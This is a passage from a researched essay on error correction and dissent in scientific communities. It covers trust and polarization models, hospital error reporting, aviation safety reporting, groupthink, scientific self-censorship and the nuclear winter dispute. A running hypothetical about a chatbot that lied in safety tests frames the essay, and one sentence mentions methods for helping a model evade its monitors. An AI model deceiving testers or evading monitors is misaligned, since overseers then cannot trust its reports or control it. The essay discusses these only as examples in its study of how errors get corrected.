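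Published data and code make such checks easier. Without them, the nonprofit would have to guess which line the engineer deleted and how she counted a lie. A dated prediction can be checked against the outcome, which shows who was right and gradually builds a record of each critic's reliability. *The emergent basis of expert trust* measures reliability in a similar way, by how well hundreds of people did when they judged the probability of statements with known answers. Betting on a prediction also makes it costly to state a view one does not hold.

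Each of these methods has gaps. A rerun would expose an engineer who posted only her luckiest result, but not one who examined ten safety claims and published only the one that failed. A company might accept losing a small bet in exchange for good publicity. And nobody can collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone, so people who disagree about extinction have to settle for smaller claims they can test in time.

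### A community of honest scientists

The nonprofit's critics might be lying, but *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) shows that a community can split permanently even if everyone is honest and wants the truth. The paper's motivating example is chronic Lyme disease. Doctors disagree over whether the infection survives a short course of antibiotics and whether long courses help. Both sides seem to want patients to recover, but many mainstream doctors regard those who prescribe long courses as quacks, and doctors on the other side suspect mainstream researchers of serving industry.

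In the model, simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two options, such as two pills. Everyone knows that pill A works half the time. Pill B works slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random probability, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, those above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, while those below use A and learn nothing new from it. Everyone then sees all the results and revises their beliefs.

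If the scientists trust each other fully, they always end up agreeing. Usually they settle on B, but sometimes they all give it up because of unlucky early results, and then nobody tests it again.

O'Connor and Weatherall add mistrust that grows with disagreement. When a colleague reports results, a scientist asks how likely it is that they really occurred:

trust = 1 − m × d × (1 − p)

Here *d* is the distance between the two scientists' beliefs, *p* is the probability she gave to those results before hearing of them, and *m* is a multiplier that sets how quickly disagreement turns into mistrust. If the two agree exactly, trust is 1. Once *m* × *d* reaches 1, trust equals *p*, so the report tells her nothing, and in the basic version it stays there at greater distances. She then applies a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for learning from uncertain evidence:

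new belief = (belief if the results occurred × trust) + (belief if they did not × (1 − trust))

Two scientists hold beliefs of 0.6 and 0.3 that B is the better pill. B succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. The first scientist tries B ten times, sees seven successes and moves to 0.88. With full trust, the second would move to 0.68. But the gap between their initial beliefs is 0.3, and she had given these results a probability of about 0.09. With a multiplier of 2, her trust is 1 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.91, or about 0.46. Her belief would be 0.26 if the results had not occurred, so her new belief is 0.68 × 0.46 + 0.26 × 0.54, or 0.45. Both have moved toward the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, and she will trust the next report less.

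O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of 2 to 20 scientists. Across all settings, 40% of runs ended with everyone favoring B, 10% with everyone favoring A, and 50% with a lasting split. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since other settings would give different ones. The effects of the multiplier are more reliable. A lasting split occurs only when the multiplier is above 1, which lets some scientists ignore others completely. Higher multipliers make splits more common and leave more scientists with the false belief. At exactly 1, everyone eventually agrees, but it takes two or three times as long as with full trust.

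In a harsher version of the model, scientists treat a report from someone they deeply mistrust as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Splits then become somewhat more common, and false beliefs spread further.

The false belief survives because only people who think B might be better try it, so the only evidence that could correct the skeptics comes from the colleagues they trust least. Something similar could happen in the chatbot dispute if only people who already doubt the figure of 40 rerun the trials.

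### Factions across unrelated questions

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) extends the model to two or three unrelated questions. Scientists now judge each other by the combined distance between their beliefs on all of them, so two people who agree completely about one pill may still ignore each other's results on it because they disagree about another.

In one set of simulations, the community starts out evenly divided on the first question. When it also splits on the second, the new division follows the old one more closely than chance would predict. The two questions are unrelated, and which camp ends up with the true belief varies from run to run. Weatherall and O'Connor note that the first belief could also represent a social identity, such as political party membership. If AI researchers behaved this way, a researcher's opinion of a proposed pause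 could determine whether colleagues believed her results about a chatbot's instructions.

Factions also form when all the beliefs develop together. The link between beliefs is strongest at moderate levels of mistrust, since extreme mistrust splits a community considering two questions into four camps instead of two. Stronger mistrust generally lowers the number of true beliefs, though a little mistrust raised it slightly in some runs, probably because slower learners are less likely to give up a good option too soon.

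These factions depend on how people combine their disagreements when deciding whom to trust. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that if scientists based trust on whichever belief they had most in common, extra topics would give them more chances to trust each other. A campaigner and an engineer who disagree about a pause but agree about publishing test data could start to build trust from that agreement.

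### Objections and newer models

Zack M. Davis (2020), in *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, a LessWrong post, rebuilt the faction model in public code because the paper did not seem to include any. Davis simplified the trust formula and still got factions. Some of the 200 simulated agents reached the truth on all three questions, while others remained wrong on at least one. This checked the result without requiring trust in the original researchers. But Davis disagreed with their description of the mistrust as defensible for each individual and harmful only to the group. Every agent in the model reports honestly, so those who suspect their opponents are mistaken. On this view, the damage comes from trust that does not match people's actual trustworthiness, and the remedy is the same calibration the nonprofit needs.

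One commenter replied that such calibration may be extremely hard. If people do shade their evidence toward what they already believe, full trust could lead everyone to the same false conclusion, which might be worse than a split in which at least one faction is right. Another noted that in Davis's version the order of the reports affects the final belief. Someone who hears a favorable result first moves away from the skeptics' view, and so gives the skeptics' report less weight than if it had come first. A perfect reasoner would reach the same conclusion in any order, so the model better describes how fairly sensible people might go wrong than how an ideal reasoner would think.

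O'Connor and Weatherall accept that mistrust is sometimes necessary. In 1954, the tobacco industry set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results. The modelers Holman and Bruner found that a community with such a member does better if scientists can learn to ignore it. In a 2025 lecture, *Polarization and Factionalization*, Weatherall recommended basing mistrust on statistics, ideally by discounting a source whose data are consistently out of line with everyone else's. Scientists following that rule would judge a source by its results instead of its opinions or motives, but the rule can hinder error correction. If most laboratories copied the nonprofit's faulty instructions, the engineer's data would be out of line with theirs and would be discounted.

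Models with quite different rules also produce splits. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews three approaches to trust that differ in almost every detail and finds that all predict high trust within communities and low trust between them. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) produces lasting disagreement without any suspicion of motives. Its agents all follow Bayes' rule and start from the same beliefs, but they are unsure how much messages get garbled as they pass from person to person, so those far from the original source end up with different beliefs from those close to it. A campaigner who hears of an experiment third-hand may therefore disagree with the experimenter even though both are honest and neither suspects the other.

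Greater trust can also spread mistakes. *Learning Whom to Trust* (Bontemps and Banerjee, 2026) presents a model in which people give more weight to colleagues who seem confident. Moderate influence speeds up the correction of mistakes, but strong influence can lock a whole population into an early error that someone made with confidence. Communities with few links between them go on disagreeing instead. Advocates who state their fears with great certainty could lock an audience that trusts them into an error, and so could confident engineers who dismiss those fears.

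Researchers have tested some of these models in the laboratory, mostly with small groups. Zollman notes that many of the models' predictions about large groups remain untested, because an experimenter can rearrange who talks to whom among five or ten people but not among ten thousand.

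## Studies of dissent and error reporting in organizations

Hospitals and airlines keep records of real mistakes, which let researchers study whether people report errors and fix them.

### Drug errors on eight hospital units

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight randomly selected units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units.

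Contrary to her expectation, Edmondson found higher error rates in units whose members thought better of their nurse manager and of each other. The investigators recorded between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, and the rates correlated at 0.74 with the manager's coaching. The association grew slightly stronger when Edmondson controlled for the severity of patients' illnesses, so sicker patients did not explain it.

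Her explanation was that the investigators could count only the errors they found, and that staff in better-led units were more willing to reveal them. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but only 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that also turned up in the charts. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, which nobody had a reason to hide, showed no relation to leadership. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed the units and ranked them by how openly they discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse said the manager had made her feel "on trial" after she hurt a patient.

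Eight units is a small sample, and the survey's direct questions about willingness to report had weaker correlations with error rates, which were not statistically significant. Edmondson also could not separate the errors people made from those investigators found, so nobody knows whether the open units harmed fewer patients. But the study gives a good reason to distrust a low error count. A research group that never publishes a correction may be very careful, or its junior members may be afraid to report mistakes.

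The open units seemed to have what Edmondson later called psychological safety, the shared belief in a group that its members can admit errors or disagree without being punished. Unlike trust, which is about whether the nonprofit gives the engineer the benefit of the doubt, psychological safety is about whether she expects to get it.

Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. Across groups, psychological safety correlated with learning behaviors such as seeking feedback and discussing errors (0.52), with sharing information (0.50) and with performance (0.29). Across individuals, it correlated with speaking up (0.31).

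The evidence on performance is less solid. Across individuals, the correlation was 0.40 for subjective ratings of performance but only 0.07 for objective measures. Published studies also found a stronger correlation (0.54) than unpublished ones (0.19). The analysis of groups found no clear difference in either comparison. Causation could also run the other way, because a successful team has fewer failures to blame anyone for.

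People who feel safe may still not pass on what they know. Edmondson and a colleague later studied nurses at nine hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing. The failures they observed were mostly problems such as missing supplies or information. In 93% of the failures, the nurse found a quick fix and told nobody who could have stopped the problem from happening again. These nurses were busy, and their profession valued solving problems alone. A researcher who finds a misleading line in a shared set of instructions might likewise delete it only from her own copy.

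### How aviation separates mistakes from misconduct

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

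The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to pay for such a system. It asked NASA to run the system because NASA does not investigate or punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and has since received more than 2.3 million reports.

A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can send NASA a report of what happened. NASA stamps the strip that carries her name, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts then delete anything from the report that could identify her or anyone else, and alert the authorities if the report points to a wider hazard. NASA does not let these analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) commits the FAA not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents.

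The FAA may still hear about the pilot's mistake from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. It can then investigate and find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The violation did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
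- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

These conditions separate honest error from misconduct without assuming that everyone is innocent. A pilot who deliberately flew too low gets no waiver, even if she reports it to NASA promptly. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the reporter's name, and it forwards reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA still has to judge whether a violation was inadvertent, which depends partly on motive, but the other conditions depend mostly on records.

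The number of reports does not show how well the system works, because a rise could reflect either a healthier safety culture or more near misses. The hospital study had the same ambiguity. In AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA welcomed a surge to more than 100,000 reports in 2023 as a good sign. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The system's contributions to particular rules are easier to trace, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activity in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight.

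### Groupthink and belief in the group's own morality

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain disastrous decisions such as the US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He proposed that a close-knit group is likely to put agreement ahead of weighing its options if it is cut off from outside experts, has a forceful leader and is under stress. One of the eight symptoms he listed is a belief in the group's inherent morality. Others include self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information. Advocates who think they are trying to save humanity could easily believe their group is inherently moral, so it matters whether that belief leads to bad decisions.

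Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink, a small number for such a famous theory. In experiments, groups unsurprisingly discussed less when researchers told them to limit discussion. Closeness among members had little effect, and groups placed under the conditions thought to cause groupthink rarely made worse decisions. No study had confirmed the whole chain from conditions to symptoms to faulty decision-making.

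Historical cases offer somewhat more support. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes an analysis by Tetlock and colleagues of ten government decisions. They found that faults in an organization's structure and procedures were associated with a push for agreement, while cohesion was largely unrelated to it. The jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms. The researchers who studied the jury mainly credited its methodical way of reaching a decision.

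Findings on the morality symptom, a group's belief that it is good, are particularly inconsistent. Janis found every symptom except this one in the Watergate cover-up, although an earlier analyst, Raven, had found it there. Two analyses of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger also disagreed about whether it was present. The analysts knew how badly these decisions had turned out, which may have affected what they saw in the records. In an earlier study of public statements, Tetlock found that leaders in Janis's groupthink cases praised their own side more than other leaders did but were no harsher about their opponents. Groupthink research therefore gives little reason to think that a group's belief in its own goodness causes bad decisions. There is better evidence that isolation and careless procedure do.

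### Loyal dissenters and appointed ones

The psychologist Dominic Packer offers one reason why close-knit groups do not always silence dissent. His normative conflict model (2008) predicts that people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms but will challenge a norm they think is harming the group. In *Avoiding Groupthink* (2009), he reported that strongly identified members voiced dissent about the group's shared problems, while weakly identified members kept quiet.

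Loyalty differs from the moral conviction that helped students resist a majority on torture. Whether it leads a member to speak up depends on what she thinks will hurt the group. A loyal employee of the chatbot nonprofit might insist on correcting the figure of 40 because public exposure of the error would ruin the organization's credibility. She might also stay quiet out of loyalty if she thought the correction would do more damage than the error.

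Groups that lack a dissenter sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favored plan as an exercise. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that sincere dissenters led people to more and better solutions than appointed ones did. In a related experiment from the same year, summarized in *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, people who faced a sincere dissenter had a greater share of original thoughts, considered the opposite position more and were more likely to change their attitudes. The devil's advocate led people to think of more support for what they already believed. Appointing one could therefore make a group more confident in a mistaken view.

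Appointing a critic can still help in some settings. In an experiment on repeated financial decisions, groups of three were less likely to escalate their commitment to an earlier choice if one member played devil's advocate, but only when the members had initially disagreed. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggested a more demanding substitute, in which a member spends several days writing out why the decision is wrong and then answers questions about it.

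### Suppressing results to prevent harm

Some scientists hold back findings because they fear that publication will hurt people. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, 2023) define scientific censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality. This includes retractions and rejections by journals, as well as informal pressure such as a warning that a topic will damage someone's career. They argue that the censors are often scientists who want to protect vulnerable groups, their colleagues or themselves. Clark told Undark (*The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science*, 2023) that scientists care a lot about their status among their peers.

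Clark and colleagues cite a national survey in which 34% of US faculty said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. Another survey asked 468 psychology professors about conclusions that are taboo in their field. Those who believed the conclusions were true censored themselves more, so anyone judging expert opinion from open discussion would underestimate support for those conclusions. Clark and colleagues also cite a database from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, which contains 64 cases in which scholars tried to have a peer punished for scholarship. Nearly all of these cases involved concerns about harm.

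This evidence has clear limits. People who say they are worried about harm may have other reasons, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing a good paper can look much like rejecting a bad one. FIRE (2021) says its database covers only direct attempts to sanction scholars for ideological reasons and omits other incidents that may be just as worrying. In *Censorship or inclusion?* (2024), Darlow and Gray pointed out that a survey from New Zealand had a very low response rate, and argued that censorship would be unnecessary if vulnerable groups took part in research about their own communities. In *Reply to Darlow and Gray* (2024), Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues accepted the point about the survey but doubted that such participation would end the suppression. They added that nobody has measured whether this kind of censorship does more good than harm.

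Heterodox Academy (2023), which promotes open inquiry and viewpoint diversity, says that 24 of the original paper's 39 authors are its members. Their membership is a reason to check whether they left out surveys that found less censorship.

Clark and colleagues allow that caution may be reasonable for research that raises the risk of nuclear war, pandemics or other existential catastrophes. Some AI research could qualify, such as a working method for helping a model evade its monitors. The engineer's finding that a chatbot lied 3 times instead of 40 would not, because it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A campaigner might still want to keep it quiet for fear that the public would become complacent. That motive would be unselfish, but the error would still go uncorrected. Clark and colleagues also warn that scientists may hold papers that seem important or socially desirable to lower standards,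 which could leave the most critical topics with the weakest research.

### A research community without a manager

Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that a unit's openness depended a lot on particular doctors and nurse managers and was "very much a local phenomenon". Her findings should therefore apply most directly to a single research team. The wider AI safety community has no common manager, but funders, heads of organizations and popular writers probably have the most similar role, because everyone can see their reactions. If one of them publicly thanked the engineer for her rerun, junior researchers elsewhere might worry less about raising their own doubts, though none of these studies tested that.

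Public attacks can silence researchers even if no employer punishes them. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 scientists and surveyed 82 whose federal health grants had come under public attack as a waste of taxpayers' money. The National Institutes of Health defended every grant and withdrew no funding. Even so, about half of the scientists said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter said they had dropped entire topics.

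Aviation's reporting system would be hard to copy because researchers fear losing their reputations, and no one can waive that loss the way the FAA can waive a fine. In a small field, even an anonymous description of an experiment may identify the person who ran it. But a neutral organization could still collect confidential reports of flawed test instructions and warn other teams that use them, which would address the problem that led to the crash of Flight 514. Funders and forum moderators could also follow the FAA's distinction by announcing in advance that they will not penalize honest mistakes that researchers disclose promptly, but will treat hiding results as misconduct. Because the community has few formal reports to count, it would have to rely on independent reruns to detect errors, as the hospital studies relied on chart reviews.

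A loose community has the advantage that nobody can order its critics to stop. Simmons (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Writing a Reply Paper*, quotes the philosopher of science David Hull, who thought that factions are useful because scientists hold their opponents' work to higher standards than their own. This scrutiny helps only if the critics discuss the work. *Letters to the editor in response to studies of guns* found that letters about firearm research were less scientific and less civil than letters about other topics in the same journals. A researcher who receives many such letters may miss the one that identifies a mistake.

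## Nuclear winter: doubting a calculation that served the cause of peace

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war would block out the sun and freeze much of the world. Five American scientists announced it in 1983, when the United States and the Soviet Union together had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons. If the theory was right, a large nuclear attack would be suicidal even if nobody struck back, which gave disarmament campaigners a powerful argument. A scientist who found a flaw in the theory might therefore keep quiet for unselfish reasons, as some scientists do when they think their findings could hurt people.

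### The model and its results

The theory grew out of research on Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived there in late 1971, a dust storm was covering the whole planet. The dust absorbed sunlight high in the atmosphere, which warmed the air and left the ground unusually cold. Carl Sagan, a Cornell astronomer later famous for the television series *Cosmos*, studied this cooling with James Pollack and Brian Toon of NASA. They applied what they had learned to volcanic eruptions on Earth, and their results agreed well with measured temperatures. In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would set fire to cities and forests, producing enormous amounts of smoke.

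Sagan, Pollack and Toon wrote *Nuclear winter* (1983) with Richard Turco and Thomas Ackerman and published it in *Science*. For each of several dozen imagined wars, the five estimated how much smoke and dust would rise, how much sunlight the particles would absorb, how cold the ground would get and how long the particles would take to fall. Their main case was a 5,000-megaton war, with a fifth of the explosive power used on cities and industry.

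Their model was one-dimensional. It followed light and heat up and down through the atmosphere but had no geography, no winds to break up the smoke and no oceans to warm the land. A model like this can show that an effect is worth studying, but it is a poor guide to the weather in a particular place, such as Iowa. The five scientists themselves called their results "necessarily imprecise".

*Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983) described the results to readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine. In the main case, daylight fell to a few percent of normal. Temperatures on land, except near the coasts, dropped to −25 °C and stayed below freezing for months, even if the war was in summer. A war of only 100 megatons, all exploded over cities, would be almost as bad.

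### How the public heard about it

Sagan's *Parade* article came out on October 30, 1983, nearly eight weeks before the paper in *Science*. The next day he told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished his findings were "only a ghost story", according to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. Seitz (2016), in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, reports that a public-relations firm that helped with the announcement received an $80,000 retainer before other scientists had begun to review the work. Russell Seitz was the theory's most persistent critic, and he wrote much of this account in 1986 as a visiting scholar at Harvard.

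The review took place in April 1983 at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Parade*, Sagan wrote that more than 100 scientists had carefully scrutinized the results and seemed to agree on the overall conclusion. But in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) put attendance at almost 100, and attendance does not show agreement. Most of the participants Seitz interviewed did not remember a warm reception. Kosta Tsipis of MIT, who was one of them, said that a Soviet scientist had told the group, "You're playing with toys." People therefore noticed the model's weaknesses early and reported them to its authors, so the first two steps of error correction worked. But the public heard little about these objections.

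Sagan's two articles also treated evidence differently. In *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes. In *Parade*, he wrote that scientific conservatism was of doubtful value with billions of lives at stake, and asked whether it was more conservative to assume that the effects would be milder than calculated. The high stakes justified caution, but they did not make −25 °C more likely. Sagan told *Parade* readers that the effects might be milder than he and his colleagues had calculated, but he thought it more likely that they had missed further harm. He also saw "a real possibility" of human extinction.

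Sagan was equally open about his political aim of cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size. He attributed resistance to such warnings partly to psychology, writing in *Foreign Affairs* that most people practice denial about nuclear war and that policymakers might see the findings as a rebuke for their part in the arms race. This was a mild form of motive attribution, made before most scientists had a chance to read the paper.

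### Private doubts

According to Seitz, the physicist Freeman Dyson thought in early 1984 that the paper was "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" but despaired of correcting the public record. "Who wants to be accused of being in favor of nuclear war?" he asked. Around the same time, the MIT physicist Victor Weisskopf reportedly said, "The science is terrible, but, perhaps the psychology is good." Seitz also quotes the Nobel laureate Richard Feynman as doubting that the authors knew what they were talking about.

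These remarks call for some caution, because Seitz was campaigning against the theory when he published them and he chose which ones to print. He quotes Sagan's sentence about standards of evidence accurately, but nobody can check what was said in private. None of the remarks identifies a particular error. If Dyson's is genuine, though, it is unusually direct evidence of moral pressure, because he gave fear of the accusation as his reason for staying quiet. Weisskopf's suggests a different motive. He may have held back criticism because he supported the cause and liked the theory's effect on the public.

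Sagan had consulted these people. In his *Foreign Affairs* article, he thanked Dyson, Weisskopf and even Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb, for discussions or for reviewing a draft. He added that they bore no responsibility for his conclusions but did not say whether any of them disagreed.

Turco, who helped develop the theory and coined the phrase "nuclear winter", told *The New York Times* in 1990 that he had never believed a nuclear winter could wipe out humanity by itself. He called that idea a speculation "of others, including Carl Sagan".

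### The charge of political science

Critics accused the scientists who predicted nuclear winter of bending science to promote disarmament. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller said that nobody knew enough to be sure a war would cool the climate, though he did not deny that it might. He also had an interest in the answer, because his laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, designed nuclear weapons and gained from the arms buildup that Sagan opposed.

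Other critics are harder to dismiss this way. George Rathjens of MIT chaired the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group, and still called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. In January 1986, the MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that the research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity".

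The strongest complaints were about how the work was presented. The *Science* paper left out many of the model's details and referred readers to a document "in preparation", which Seitz says never came out. He also found that Sagan had quoted a passage about mass extinction from a companion paper in *Science* whose published version did not contain it. The companion paper was still awaiting publication when Sagan cited it, so the passage may have been cut in editing.

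None of this establishes bad faith, but it suggests that Sagan oversold his results. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, concluded that political interests seemed to have influenced both some of the models' assumptions and the criticisms of them. In 1990 Turco described his critics Rathjens and Seitz as "nonspecialists with political axes to grind", but this did not answer Rathjens's claim that the cooling would be only about 9 °C.

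### How the numbers came down

In December 1983, the same month as the *Science* paper, two Soviet researchers published a better model, a three-dimensional simulation that included winds and geography. It still showed a severe temperature drop of about 20 °C, with regional variations. US and international agencies then funded several large studies.

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, did the most to revise the original prediction of nuclear winter. In their three-dimensional model, winds carried heat from the oceans inland, the smoke spread unevenly, and rain washed some of the smoke out. In February 1986, Schneider told a meeting at NASA that July temperatures in the middle of the United States might stay above 10 °C after a severe war of 6,500 megatons. That summer, he and Thompson wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the global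 apocalypse originally predicted now had "a vanishingly low level of probability".

In their 1986 article "Nuclear Winter Reappraised," Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider described the likely result of a nuclear war as closer to a nuclear autumn, though they still expected large effects on climate. A Denver newspaper reported that some disarmament supporters called Schneider a fascist for the article. If the report is accurate, moral pressure continued after the private doubts of 1984 but did not stop the correction.

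In January 1990, the original five authors published a new paper in *Science*. They maintained that their basic physics was right, but now predicted that a full-scale war in midsummer would cool the northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20 °C. This was a bigger retreat than Browne's report in *The New York Times* suggests. The report compared the new figure with a drop of 15 to 25 °C in the first paper, but Sagan's −25 °C was the temperature the land would reach. Reaching it from even a cool 10 °C day would take a drop of 35 °C.

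Schneider told the newspaper that the two groups' numbers had roughly converged and that he no longer had a major problem with the authors' figures. The remaining disputes were mostly about quantities, such as how much material would burn. Turco assumed a total of about 5 billion metric tons. Richard Small, who had examined building blueprints, put the maximum at about 1.5 billion for the United States alone and less for Europe and the Soviet Union. One researcher was pleased to see the authors "acting like scientists again".

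### The Kuwait oil fires

A year later, the theory was partly tested. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and was threatening to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. In January 1991, Sagan and the physicist Fred Singer, a longtime critic of nuclear winter, went on the television program *Nightline* to debate the likely effects. Sagan expected the sun to heat the sooty smoke and lift it into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, where it could linger and harm agriculture in South Asia. Singer expected the smoke to rise about 3,000 feet and wash out within three to five days.

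Iraqi troops later set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke generally rose to about 10,000 feet, reached 20,000 at most and stayed in the air for a few days. It blackened the sky and cooled the Persian Gulf by several degrees, but the rest of Asia was spared. Singer had misjudged the height but was right that the effects would be limited. Sagan admitted his mistake in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*.

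This was a useful correction because both men had committed themselves in public before the result was known. Researchers who flew through the Kuwaiti smoke found less soot than the nuclear winter models had assumed, so they had measurements to justify lowering one of the theory's inputs. The fires did not refute nuclear winter, because an oil well makes a narrow plume that mixes with clean air, while a burning city could send up a much larger mass of hot smoke.

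### Newer models and the argument over soot

Research revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and others began applying modern climate models to the question. In one simulation, a war using most of the world's nuclear weapons put 150 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere. The world cooled by an average of 7 to 8 °C for years, compared with about 5 °C in the last ice age, and large areas of North America cooled by more than 20 °C. The researchers also studied a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. According to a 2014 study, such a war would bring the coldest average temperatures in a thousand years.

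These results depend on soot reaching the stratosphere. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, simulated the fires themselves and found that very little soot would get that high after a regional war. Robock and Toon published a rebuttal, and several later studies also contradicted the Los Alamos result. How much soot reaches the stratosphere depends largely on how densely a city is packed with flammable material and how much smoke rain removes.

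The argument about motives has revived as well. Ross, a historian, complains that weapons-laboratory scientists ignore their own employers' interests while implying that university researchers are politically motivated. He then says that keeping the option of a nuclear first strike "seems to be an abiding objective" of the laboratory scientists. He relies heavily on a few remarks by one Los Alamos climate scientist, which are thin evidence of a whole group's aims. His complaint that the laboratories do not work with university researchers is more useful, because the laboratories could start doing so without first proving their good faith.

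*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. Robock (2025), in *Earth in Flames*, had hoped the review would remind the world of the danger of keeping nuclear arsenals, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, funded it, so either side could have found a reason to distrust it. The committee ran no models of its own and largely avoided ranking the competing studies. It found that many earlier studies had assumed far more warheads than countries now have, and that fires and their emissions were among the most uncertain steps in the calculation.

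The committee recommended that modelers run different models on the same inputs and compare the results. If Los Alamos and the university groups used the same city, fuel and weather, any remaining difference would have to come from the models, and nobody would need to settle who was biased. A United Nations panel is also due to report in 2027.

The main claims of 1983 have fared differently:

| Claim in 1983 | Current standing |
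|---|---|
| Smoke from burning cities could cool the planet | Widely accepted, if enough soot reaches the upper atmosphere |
| A 5,000-megaton war would bring inland temperatures of −25 °C | The authors predicted much milder cooling by 1990, though newer models again show summer frosts after the largest wars |
| A 100-megaton war would be almost as bad | Too strong, but some models show serious cooling from far smaller wars |
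| The cold would last for months | Probably too short if soot reaches the stratosphere, where newer models keep it for years |
| Humanity might become extinct | Most specialists interviewed in 1990 rejected this as a result of the cold alone |

The original model exaggerated the initial cold for the wars it described, but it may have greatly understated how long the cold would last, as Sagan himself had warned in *Parade*.

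### How long moral pressure delayed the correction

Dyson and Weisskopf reportedly condemned the paper in early 1984, and Emanuel published similarly harsh criticism in *Nature* in January 1986. Moral pressure may therefore have delayed blunt public criticism from mainstream scientists by up to two years. Some of that gap arose because physicists who thought the model crude had no better figure to offer until others had built better models. Opponents of disarmament did not wait that long. "Nuclear Winter", an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, was already examining the publicity campaign in May 1985. The public mostly lacked criticism from people who also wanted fewer nuclear weapons, whom Sagan's supporters would have found hardest to call warmongers.

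The pressure probably delayed the scientific work much less. A modeler could add oceans and winds without accusing anyone of dishonesty or taking a position on disarmament. Thompson and Schneider's criticism therefore mainly required a computer and a grant, rather than the courage that Dyson's required. Both sides also wanted the answer, campaigners because a better model might strengthen their case, and military planners because they needed to know whether their own attack would ruin their country's harvests. And the original paper included a number that other groups could try to reproduce with their existing climate models.

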